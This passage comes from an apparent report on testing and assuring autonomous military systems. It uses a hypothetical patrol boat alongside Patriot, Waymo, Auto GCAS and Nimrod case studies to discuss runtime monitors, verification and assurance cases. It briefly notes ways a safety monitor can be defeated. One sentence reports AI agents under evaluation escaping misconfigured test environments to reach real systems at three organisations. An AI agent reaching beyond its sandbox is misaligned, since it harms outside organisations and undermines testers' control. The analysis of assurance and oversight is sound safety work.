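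*CAMUS* (2019) points out that any grid of pixel values is an image, but few grids make sense and nobody can describe which ones do. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem in a network that Audi developed to choose a car's next position from camera images, by training an additional component to recognise the relevant property of the input. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) similarly proposes training a second network to recognise stop signs, then proving that the car slows down whenever the second network recognises one. The value of the proof therefore depends on the second network's accuracy, because if both networks miss a faded sign, the car can drive through without violating the proven property.

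Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network being checked. *Generate and Verify* (2020) does this for a car that estimates its distance from a lane marking. The generator turns a few meaningful numbers, such as the car's position, into an image, and a verification tool tries to prove a property of the combined network for every setting of those numbers. If the proof fails, engineers can look at the image that caused the error. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also verifies a combined network of this kind.

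The 2026 competition included an image generator joined to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs: sideways position, heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 queries about it. A proof of this kind removes the uncertainty between sampled cases, which is real progress, but it covers only images that the generator can produce, so the reality gap remains. For the patrol boat, the proof would not cover low sun on wet salt if the generator had never learned to produce it.

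Rather than rely on learned components being free of faults, Bloomfield and Rushby would surround them with simpler systems that catch their mistakes.

### A monitor with the power to take over

Runtime assurance is one way to catch those mistakes. It has four parts: an untrusted controller, a monitor, a switching rule and a safe fallback. On the patrol boat, the neural network steers while the monitor measures the distance to the nearest vessel. When the distance falls to a set limit, the switching rule transfers control from the network to a simple program that stops the boat.

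The limit must allow for more than the boat's stopping distance. Suppose the boat needs 200 metres to stop from 30 knots. It travels almost 8 metres during a half-second delay, and the measured distance could be wrong by 10 metres. A kayak paddling towards it at 2 metres a second covers about 50 metres while it slows down. The monitor therefore has to act at around 270 metres. If the sensors can detect a kayak at only 220 metres in fog, the monitor will act too late, so it also needs a rule that limits speed in poor visibility. At 20 knots, the required distance drops to about 140 metres if stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

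Engineers can prove that a monitor this simple will stop the boat in time whatever the network does, provided the measured distances are within their stated error and the brakes work as specified. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it still holds after retraining. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove enough about neural networks themselves.

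A monitor can also adjust commands instead of taking over completely. One method uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the boat, h could be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the kayak minus the distance needed to stop. The monitor makes the smallest change to the steering or speed that satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α at 0.1 per second, the spare distance may shrink by up to 10 metres a second when 100 metres remain, by 1 metre a second when 10 remain, and not at all at zero. The boat slows gradually instead of stopping abruptly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to the X-62A.

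Defining the limit is often the hard part. The Department of Defense guidebook calls it a significant challenge to work out a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. The monitor also uses computing power and needs its own verification and validation.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence for runtime assurance in fielded systems comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Fighter pilots can black out or become disoriented in tight turns and fly into the ground. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a stored terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, takes over and flies a recovery manoeuvre.

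The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16s in late 2014. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites an estimate that the system would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life. By 2023, it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*.

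Much of the design work went into keeping the system from acting when it shouldn't. Pilots call an unnecessary or badly timed takeover a nuisance, and they might switch off a system that often interrupts them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until after a human pilot would normally have pulled up, then recovers hard. Requirements listed in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) forbid it from acting during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

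This is strong evidence that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft from a controller that has stopped working properly. But in Auto GCAS that controller is a human pilot, and the system contains no machine learning. Its problem is also easier than the patrol boat's, because the terrain it must avoid is fixed and mapped, whereas the boat must avoid moving objects such as kayaks. The number of rescues is also not enough to calculate a miss rate, which requires the number of times the system should have acted and didn't.

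There is less public evidence from learned controllers. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes NASA test flights from 2006 to 2008 with a neural network that kept learning in the air, including trials with control-surface faults. The programme raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions, and NASA started a new project in 2009 with more emphasis on validation and verification. The X-62A's more recent HAVE HOLIDAYS tests have no public failure rate. Engineers are also working on monitored neural networks for spacecraft. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) of how long learned controllers and their monitors take to run on space processors.

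### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that measures distance can't help if the boat's sensors never register the kayak. Engineers can add a detector that raises an alarm when the camera image is unlike the training data, so the boat slows down before the network makes a mistake. The simplest detector uses the network's confidence in its label, but networks can assign high confidence to images unlike any they were trained on. Another compares the network's internal values for the new image with those for the training images and raises an alarm if they are far apart.

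The detector catches very unfamiliar images more reliably than slightly unfamiliar ones. Suppose it gives familiar images an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and engineers set the alarm at 1.64 so that 5% of familiar images trigger it. If a cracked lens raises the average score to 4, the detector catches about 99% of those images. If slightly thicker fog raises the average only to 1, it catches about 26%.

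The fog in this example is more realistic than the changes researchers often use to test detectors. They often take test images from an unrelated collection, which are easy to tell apart from the training data. Conditions at sea usually change gradually, through thickening fog, a slowly clouding lens or a new design of kayak. A detector with a high detection rate on unrelated images may still miss these changes, so testers need to measure it separately on each kind of change they expect.

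False alarms are also a problem when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose the detector makes one decision per mission and the thicker fog occurs in 1 mission out of 200. In 10,000 missions, it would catch 13 of the 50 foggy ones and raise about 500 false alarms. Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms, but the detector would then miss more of the foggy missions.

An image's unfamiliarity doesn't reliably predict whether the network will make an error. The network might recognise kayaks in a new harbour but miss one on an ordinary grey morning. An enemy who knows how the detector works can also look for a disturbance that causes an error without triggering the alarm.

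### When fog defeats the controller and the monitor

Suppose the boat's controller fails dangerously in 1 mission out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the two fail independently, both fail in 1 mission out of 100,000. Runtime assurance looks attractive because two modestly reliable components seem to make one very reliable system.

The general formula doesn't assume independence:

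P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the controller has failed)

Now suppose half of the controller's failures happen in fog, and fog also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all the failures in fog and 1% of the others, or about half of the total. Both then fail in about 1 mission out of 2,000, 50 times the rate in the first calculation. Testing the monitor only on clear days would still give a miss rate of 1%.

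Measuring the second probability directly is slow. Under the zero-failure rule, the monitor must catch all of 299 controller failures to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%. At one failure per 1,000 missions, that takes about 299,000 missions. Testers can speed this up by inserting faults into the controller, but the result is only useful if the inserted faults occur in the same conditions as real ones. For example, faults inserted only in clear weather would not show whether the monitor catches failures in fog.

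Designers can reduce shared failures by giving the monitor different sensors. If the network relies on a camera, the monitor might use radar, which works in fog. But a kayak reflects little radar energy and can disappear among the waves, so both sensors may miss it in rough, foggy seas. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for such systems are difficult to build without using AI to perceive the surroundings. They suggest guarding the AI-based guards with layers of simpler or different systems, down to conventional equipment that engineers fully understand. Each layer helps only with failures that the others don't share, so testers still have to look for conditions that defeat several layers at once.

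### When no fallback is safe

Runtime assurance depends on the system having something safe to do when the monitor takes over. A failed train can stop on the track, but a weapon may have no equivalent. A patrol boat that stops under fire is an easy target, one that turns back may leave a convoy unprotected, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. If jamming caused the problem, the boat may not know which way to turn back. Even for Auto GCAS, the requirements forbid a recovery in some situations.

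The objection is serious, but how much it matters depends on the mission. Suppose the monitor stops the boat in 1 mission out of 100, mostly because of false alarms, and the enemy destroys one in ten of the stopped boats. The monitor then leads to the loss of one boat per 1,000 missions, which is about how often the controller would have failed without it. In peacetime, the same false alarms would cause only delays. Even in war, a commander might reasonably accept losing a boat with nobody aboard to avoid killing a paddler, but the choice is much harder if the boat is protecting a crewed ship.

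A weapon deciding whether to fire can often fall back on holding fire. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the commander's limits should break off or ask an operator. Holding fire is usually the safer mistake when the target might be a fishing boat, but not when it is a missile about to hit a ship. A monitor for that kind of defensive weapon must raise very few false alarms, and there may be no time to ask an operator.

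An enemy can also exploit a fallback. If the boat always stops for a vessel within 270 metres, a few cheap dinghies can hold it in place. Designers can give the boat several fallbacks, such as slowing down, turning away or asking an operator, but then the monitor has to select the safest one, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

Commanders may therefore want to relax the monitor or switch it off in battle, as F-16 pilots can with Auto GCAS. The boat would then depend only on the untrusted controller, which has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse. A programme office that allows this needs evidence of how the controller performs without the monitor under enemy fire and jamming, where live data are hardest to collect.

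## What fielded systems show about rare conditions

Once a system is in service, it encounters conditions that no tester staged. When it fails, investigators can ask whether its makers didn't know about the condition that caused the failure, knew about it but never tested it, or tested it and misjudged the result. More trials would help in the first two cases but would do little in the third, where the evidence already existed and nobody acted on it.

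### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

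The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend when the missile hit at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) system sent out a signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

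Several conditions had to coincide. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending towards its base. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and saw little of the wider air picture.

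These conditions weren't independent. The British board of inquiry believed that poor communications may have contributed to the missing codes, so multiplying their separate probabilities would have understated the risk. The board also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. The board says the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds.

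After this accident, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had checked again. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed in April. Radio interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18.

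US Central Command gave a somewhat different account. It concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

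Most of the weaknesses were known before the war. The Defense Science Board said the poor performance of the encrypted IFF mode was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had revealed it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for these errors but never tested that assumption. *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Department of Defense history of the 1991 Gulf War, reports that stray signals from jamming pods, airport radars and other equipment had caused Patriot to detect false targets until engineers changed the software and shielded the backs of the radars.

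| What went wrong in 2003 | What the military already knew | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Software took an aircraft for a missile | Operational tests had shown such errors | Tested and misjudged |
| IFF gave no reply | Exercises had shown poor performance | Tested and misjudged |
| Interference created a false missile | It had happened in 1991 | Known, and apparently solved |
| Crews didn't catch the software's mistakes | The Army assumed that they would | Known but untested |
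| Readying the launchers made one fire | Commanders had only just introduced the standby rule | Too new to have been tested |

The war also differed from the one Patriot's designers had in mind when they automated the system to cope with heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board counted only nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft, or about 1 per 20,000 flights. In a hypothetical war with 900 enemy missiles and 4,100 friendly flights, the same error rate would cause 0.2 wrongful shootdowns on average, and only about 1 engagement in 4,500 would hit a friendly aircraft. In Iraq, 2 of the 11 engagements by American units did. A test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft would have made the same software look much safer.

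Putting most of the blame on the crews would be unfair. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the crew who hit the Tornado had followed existing procedures. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, some of the skills operators need to track aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the controls.

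A person who can override a machine is part of the system, so testers need to measure how often that person catches its mistakes. Hawley found that Army testers instead concentrated on hardware and software, and relied largely on questionnaires to assess how operators affected the system. Similar errors occurred in a later operational test of new Patriot software. By 2017 the Army had changed its training and increased oversight of firing decisions, but such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

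### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless taxis have a much larger public record than any autonomous weapon. Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American areas by the end of June 2026. It claims they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer).

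These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about three. With so few crashes, the true average for Waymo's fleet could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The real reduction is still large, between about 85% and 99% at 95% confidence, if the human benchmark is exact. There is little evidence on deaths alone, because human drivers would have caused only about three fatal events over that distance at the national rate Kalra and Paddock used.

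The comparison sensibly counts every crash regardless of fault, so Waymo can't improve its score by blaming other drivers, and it uses human crash rates from the areas where Waymo's cars operate. According to Quartz (2026), the research has passed peer review and Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities. But analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. An operator can also suspend service in a storm. The record therefore supports a claim about the conditions in which Waymo chooses to operate, but provides little evidence about other conditions.

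In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, failed in a way that would have been hard to predict from mileage figures. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

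Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after most minor crashes, but it was dangerous with a person trapped under the car. This condition was already known, since human drivers also trap people under cars. Tests of the fallback need to include cases where the system has misclassified what just happened, as well as cases where it has classified it correctly.

### The stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one. The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation in October. A school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 such incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

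Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It had updated the whole fleet by 17 November and said it believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Another incident followed on 12 January 2026, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry.

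Any one car rarely encounters a stopped school bus, but the situation is well known enough that traffic law has special rules for it. There is no public record of how thoroughly Waymo tested its cars for this situation before launch. The company evaluated its November update but was too confident about the result, so by then the problem belonged in the "tested and misjudged" category.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported about two dozen incidents by January in which Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses. None involved a collision. The article also quoted Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The company's main comparison counts crashes, so driving past a stopped bus doesn't worsen its published figures unless the car hits a child.

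At least one of the incidents also involved a human error. When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a scene with confidence, it can request help from a remote assistant. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reported that an assistant's mistake allowed a car to pass a school bus in Austin. The headline overstates the NTSB's findings, since the agency was still working to determine the probable cause in September.

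In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman uses the buses to argue that companies can't simply fix such problems through training. He cites a WIRED report that the Austin district tried and failed to help Waymo teach its cars to stop. He suspects, but can't show, that bad behavior is harder to correct when one neural network learns the whole task of driving. More broadly, he argues that roads have a "heavy tail" of rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each of which a car encounters once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles, and fixing the first hundred that cause trouble removes only 1% of them.

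A growing fleet also meets rare situations more often. Waymo (2026) counted just over 220 million miles by the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace, something that happens once in 10 million miles comes up about five times a quarter. These encounters are dangerous if the cars handle them badly, but they also give engineers data that no test track could provide.

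### From roads to the battlefield

Waymo's 271 million miles help predict how its cars will perform next month largely because school bus drivers don't change their signals to confuse the cars. An enemy keeps looking for conditions that defeat the patrol boat, so success in past battles is weaker evidence of future performance than success in past traffic, especially if the enemy has had time to study the system.

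The record of self-driving cars is more useful for failures that don't depend on an enemy. No Iraqi action caused the Patriot batteries to misclassify friendly aircraft. A navy could make the same kind of mistake with its own patrol boats, or build in a fallback that makes an accident worse, as Cruise did.

Koopman considers remote help essential for today's robotaxis, but it transfers badly to war. For it to work, the car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant needs enough information, time and control to give it. Jamming can cut the link just when a patrol boat most needs help. If a navy tests its boats only with a working link and a crew ashore, the tests don't show how the boats will perform when they have to fight without them.

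In Ukraine, both sides use autonomous guidance largely because of jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone normally steers it by radio while watching its video, and jammers near the target often break the connection during the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen, and software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone into it without the radio link. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. In the systems that public accounts describe best, a person still chooses the target.

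Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Makers and Ukrainian officials have made similar claims. An improvement is plausible, since a drone that loses contact with its pilot would otherwise usually miss. But both the makers and the government have reasons to advertise success, and nobody has published the launch records needed to check the size of the effect independently.

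A reported hit rate could vary a great deal depending on which launches it includes. Suppose operators launch 100 drones, of which 50 crash or lose their way before the software locks on to a target, and 40 of the other 50 hit. The guidance succeeds in 80% of the cases where it takes over, but only 40% of the drones launched hit their targets. Operators may also choose clear days and easy targets. Readers can learn almost nothing about performance in rare conditions from a hit rate reported without the weather, the type of jammer and the number of launches.

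Developers on both sides also change software and radio frequencies within weeks or months in response to each other. This lets them correct faults much faster than a peacetime programme can, but a hit rate measured in spring may no longer apply by autumn because both the drone and the jammer may have changed.

### What the public record leaves out

Waymo chooses which results to feature on its safety website, and in June 2025 it refocused the site on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). This is reasonable because severe crashes matter most and are harder to overlook. The company also lets outsiders download the underlying data, which is more than any military does. However, the headline figures don't cover the incidents involving school buses.

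A failure rate depends on which count of uses the failures are divided by, and the wrong count can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to 1 in about 20,000 coalition flights, but 18% of American engagements. With only 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 2% to 52%. The Defense Science Board adds that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation tiny. Someone deciding whether to fly near a Patriot battery needs the rate per flight, while an officer about to approve a shot needs the rate per engagement.

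Secrecy hides both the failures of fielded systems and their use. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot inquiry and kept the full report classified. Outsiders know about the Tornado in such detail partly because it belonged to an ally, which held its own inquiry and published a summary. If a crewless boat hit a fishing boat at night in a war zone, there might be no public inquiry.

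Much of this knowledge also comes only after people have died. The British inquiry led to a recommendation that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, which would have been just as sensible before the accident.

A system can cause harm before it enters service. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let AI agents under evaluation reach real systems at three organisations, Anadolu Agency reported. Testers therefore have to verify that the test environment is isolated as carefully as they verify the system being tested.

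### Updating the forecast in service

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a safety argument holds only while a system operates in surroundings like those its designers considered. Monitoring after fielding can show when the surroundings no longer match, and analysts can use the results to correct the original forecast.

Suppose simulation put the patrol boat's collision rate at 1 in 20,000 missions. Analysts first decide how much that forecast is worth, by treating it as if it came from a collisions in b real missions. They then add what happens in service:

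updated rate = (a + new collisions) / (b + new missions)

This formula follows from a common choice of prior distribution, the gamma distribution. A fleet of twenty boats, each at sea for 5,000 hours a year on six-hour missions, completes about 16,700 missions a year:

| Weight given to the forecast | Rate after a year with no collisions | Rate after a year with two collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 collision in 20,000 missions | 1 in 36,700 | 1 in 12,200 |
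| 10 collisions in 200,000 missions | 1 in 21,700 | 1 in 18,100 |

If an office gives its simulator's results too much weight, two collisions will barely change its forecast. The office should therefore set that weight before the boats enter service, based on how well the simulator predicted live trials.

Collisions are too rare to give an early warning, so the fleet should also report events that happen more often. If the simulator predicts a pass within 50 metres in 5% of missions, the fleet should record about 70 in an average month. A count of 100 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and engineers could investigate before anyone gets hurt. Illegal passes of stopped school buses gave the same kind of warning in Austin, although the school district, not the fleet, counted and reported them.

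The boats can also record how often each condition occurs. If planners expected fog with jamming in 1 mission out of 200, they should see about seven such missions a month. Seventy would mean that the enemy had changed its behaviour or that the original estimate was wrong. The analysts could then correct the forecast by reweighting their existing simulated runs, without waiting for a real collision.

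Old evidence should count for less after the enemy or the software changes. A simple way to do this is to multiply both a and b by a number below one. Halving them leaves the current estimate unchanged but makes new results shift it about twice as fast. Analysts have to choose the number by judgement, because they can't calculate how much a new jammer resembles the old one.

Monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on the data in time. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to engage it. The software counted time in tenths of a second, but its binary value for one-tenth was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

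The Army hadn't expected anyone to run a battery for so long. But The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), quoting the official report, says that data from Israeli units had revealed the problem two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. Engineers wrote a correction, which arrived there the day after the attack.

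## How the evidence is combined and who checks it

By the end of testing, the patrol boat's programme office has logs from sea trials, results from thousands of simulated missions, a proof about the monitor and perhaps some records from the first boats in service. Someone then has to work out what this evidence shows about the boat, and someone else has to check the reasoning.

Engineers combine the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose organising the approval of the Pentagon's AI around such cases. In their framework, the main claim of each case is that the system will do what its users intend, within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk. They specify "unacceptable" risk because no system is free of risk.

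The team splits this claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. The argument is the reasoning for why the main claim must be true if all the smaller ones are. An assumption is something the argument depends on but nobody has shown to be true. A doubt is a reason a claim might be false despite the evidence.

A single case can also expose problems that specialists miss when each checks only their own area. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both approve it, and neither notices that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

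### A case for fog and jamming

Suppose the programme office wants to claim that the boat collides in no more than 1 mission out of 1,000 when visibility is between 500 metres and 1 kilometre, an enemy is jamming the satellite signal, and the boat stays below 20 knots. It might divide the permitted risk among four smaller claims:

| Claim | Failures allowed in 10,000 missions | Evidence | Doubt still open |
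|---|---|---|---|
| The boat detects other vessels in time | 4 | Detection distances at sea, simulated missions | Camera and radar may both miss a low kayak among waves |
| It stops in time after detecting them | 1 | Proof about the monitor, braking trials, tests on the onboard computer | The proof assumes working brakes and accurate distances |
| It knows its position without the satellite signal | 2 | Trials against one jammer | Nobody has tried fifty jammers or a false signal |
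| It slows down or leaves if the fog gets too thick | 3 | Fog-chamber tests, records from boats in service | Fog may thicken faster than the boat notices |

The failure probabilities add up to 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true total can't be higher than this sum, whether or not the failures are independent.

The uncertainties add up too. If the testers have 95% confidence in each of the four limits, they can count on only 80% confidence that all four hold. To have 95% overall, they need 98.75% for each. Under the zero-failure rule, that raises the number of clean missions needed for the detection claim alone from about 7,500 to about 11,000. Testing the main claim directly would take 2,995 missions. Splitting it therefore saves effort only if engineers can support some of the parts with easier methods, such as a proof or thousands of detection measurements from a pier.

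A reviewer should also ask whether the four claims cover every way the boat could collide. They don't, since a ferry could run into the boat from behind while the boat does everything right. More evidence for the four claims wouldn't fix this, because the argument leaves that kind of collision out.

The direct evidence is also thin, since the 15 or so sea missions in fog with jamming are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%. Simulated missions can help within the conditions the simulator is accredited for, and conservative Bayesian inference can give some credit for sound design, but neither resolves the doubt about false satellite signals. The office can't yet justify its claim. It could narrow the claim, perhaps to fog without jamming, or pay for trials to settle the remaining doubts.

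### Approving one task at a time

Officials can approve the boat's uses in stages. They could first let it carry stores along a marked channel by day, at 10 knots, with a crewed boat close behind that can stop it. After 300 missions without a collision, the collision rate for that task is below 1% at 95% confidence. They might then withdraw the crewed boat, and later allow higher speeds, night patrols or light fog, changing one condition at a time. Each permission would specify the task, conditions and software version, and a small assurance case would support it. The X-62A's testers increased the danger in similar steps.

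This approach gets a useful boat to its crews early, and every stage produces real data. It fits Kapusta and colleagues' framework, in which each claim covers only a defined scope and engineers must recheck it at intervals or after something changes. But officials could mistake a long clean record for evidence about conditions it didn't include.

The weather may also change during a mission. If fog closes in during 1 permitted mission out of 50, a fleet that completes 16,700 missions a year will encounter it about 330 times. The boat must therefore be able to recognise fog and get home safely before officials can sensibly approve even fair-weather patrols. An enemy who learns the limits can wait for a foggy day, and commanders may then want to send the boats out anyway. The office should decide beforehand who can allow this and should record each exception. Otherwise the permitted conditions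 will widen through habit, without evidence to support the change.

### The Nimrod safety case

People who write an assurance case often want the system approved, or work for someone who does. Kapusta and colleagues give the usual definition of an assurance case, an argument "demonstrating" that a claim is true, which also encourages the writer to collect support for a decision already made.

The best-known example is the safety case, an assurance case about safety, for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated at the government's request. *The Nimrod Review*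 (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

The safety case failed even though it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In further extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave explains that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

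Thirty years of service is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, even 30 years without a comparable fire would give only a 50% chance of another 30 without one. The safety case was supposed to add evidence from a search for ways a fire could start.

In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a wider culture of "paper safety" in the armed forces. Safety cases were long and obscure, companies wrote them with too little help from the people who operated the equipment, and auditors checked only whether everyone had followed the process. His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". In another speech, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he recalled that reorganisation and funding cuts had distracted the ministry in the years before the accident. His review made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them.

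### Recording the search for counter-evidence

Defenders of assurance cases reply that the Nimrod team prepared its safety case badly, and that independent reviewers who look for evidence against the claim can prevent a repeat. This is a good answer, but the Nimrod case had an independent adviser too. Reviewers need enough time and money to run their own tests, and they shouldn't depend on the programme office for their next contract.

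The programme office also has to show reviewers the failed attempts. Suppose a boat collides in 1 mission out of 100, and its testers need 299 missions in a row without a collision to show that the rate is lower than that. The boat has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the testers start again after every collision without fixing anything, the boat has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Reviewers who see only the successful attempt could wrongly conclude that the boat meets the standard.

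The team should keep a log of doubts that records who raised each one, which test could settle it, what happened and who decided to close it. Before each test, the team should also write down what result would make it withdraw the claim. For a claim that an autonomous boat detects other craft in time, that result might be a single kayak that the boat first detects at less than 140 metres, roughly the distance it needs to stop from 20 knots. Reviewers can then check whether the team followed its own rule.

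None of this guarantees a good review. Reviewers may share the team's assumptions, as people who had watched the Nimrod fly for decades probably did. A log with 4,000 entries could also become paperwork that doesn't make the system safer. Still, a doubt logged as open, with a name and a date, is much harder to overlook than an unrecorded risk.

### Fewer testers at the Pentagon

For major American weapons, the independent reviewer is DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Congress created it in 1983 after years of weapon failures, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, campaigns against government waste and abuse. DOT&E's director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, so a programme office can't easily conceal bad results.

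In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to drop any work the law didn't require and to reduce its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), released on 30 June. Military Times (2026) reported that the order cut DOT&E's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. DOT&E later regained some, and GAO's table shows 45 in January 2026. The naval section, which would probably oversee the patrol boat, fell from 15 posts to 6, then rose to 8.

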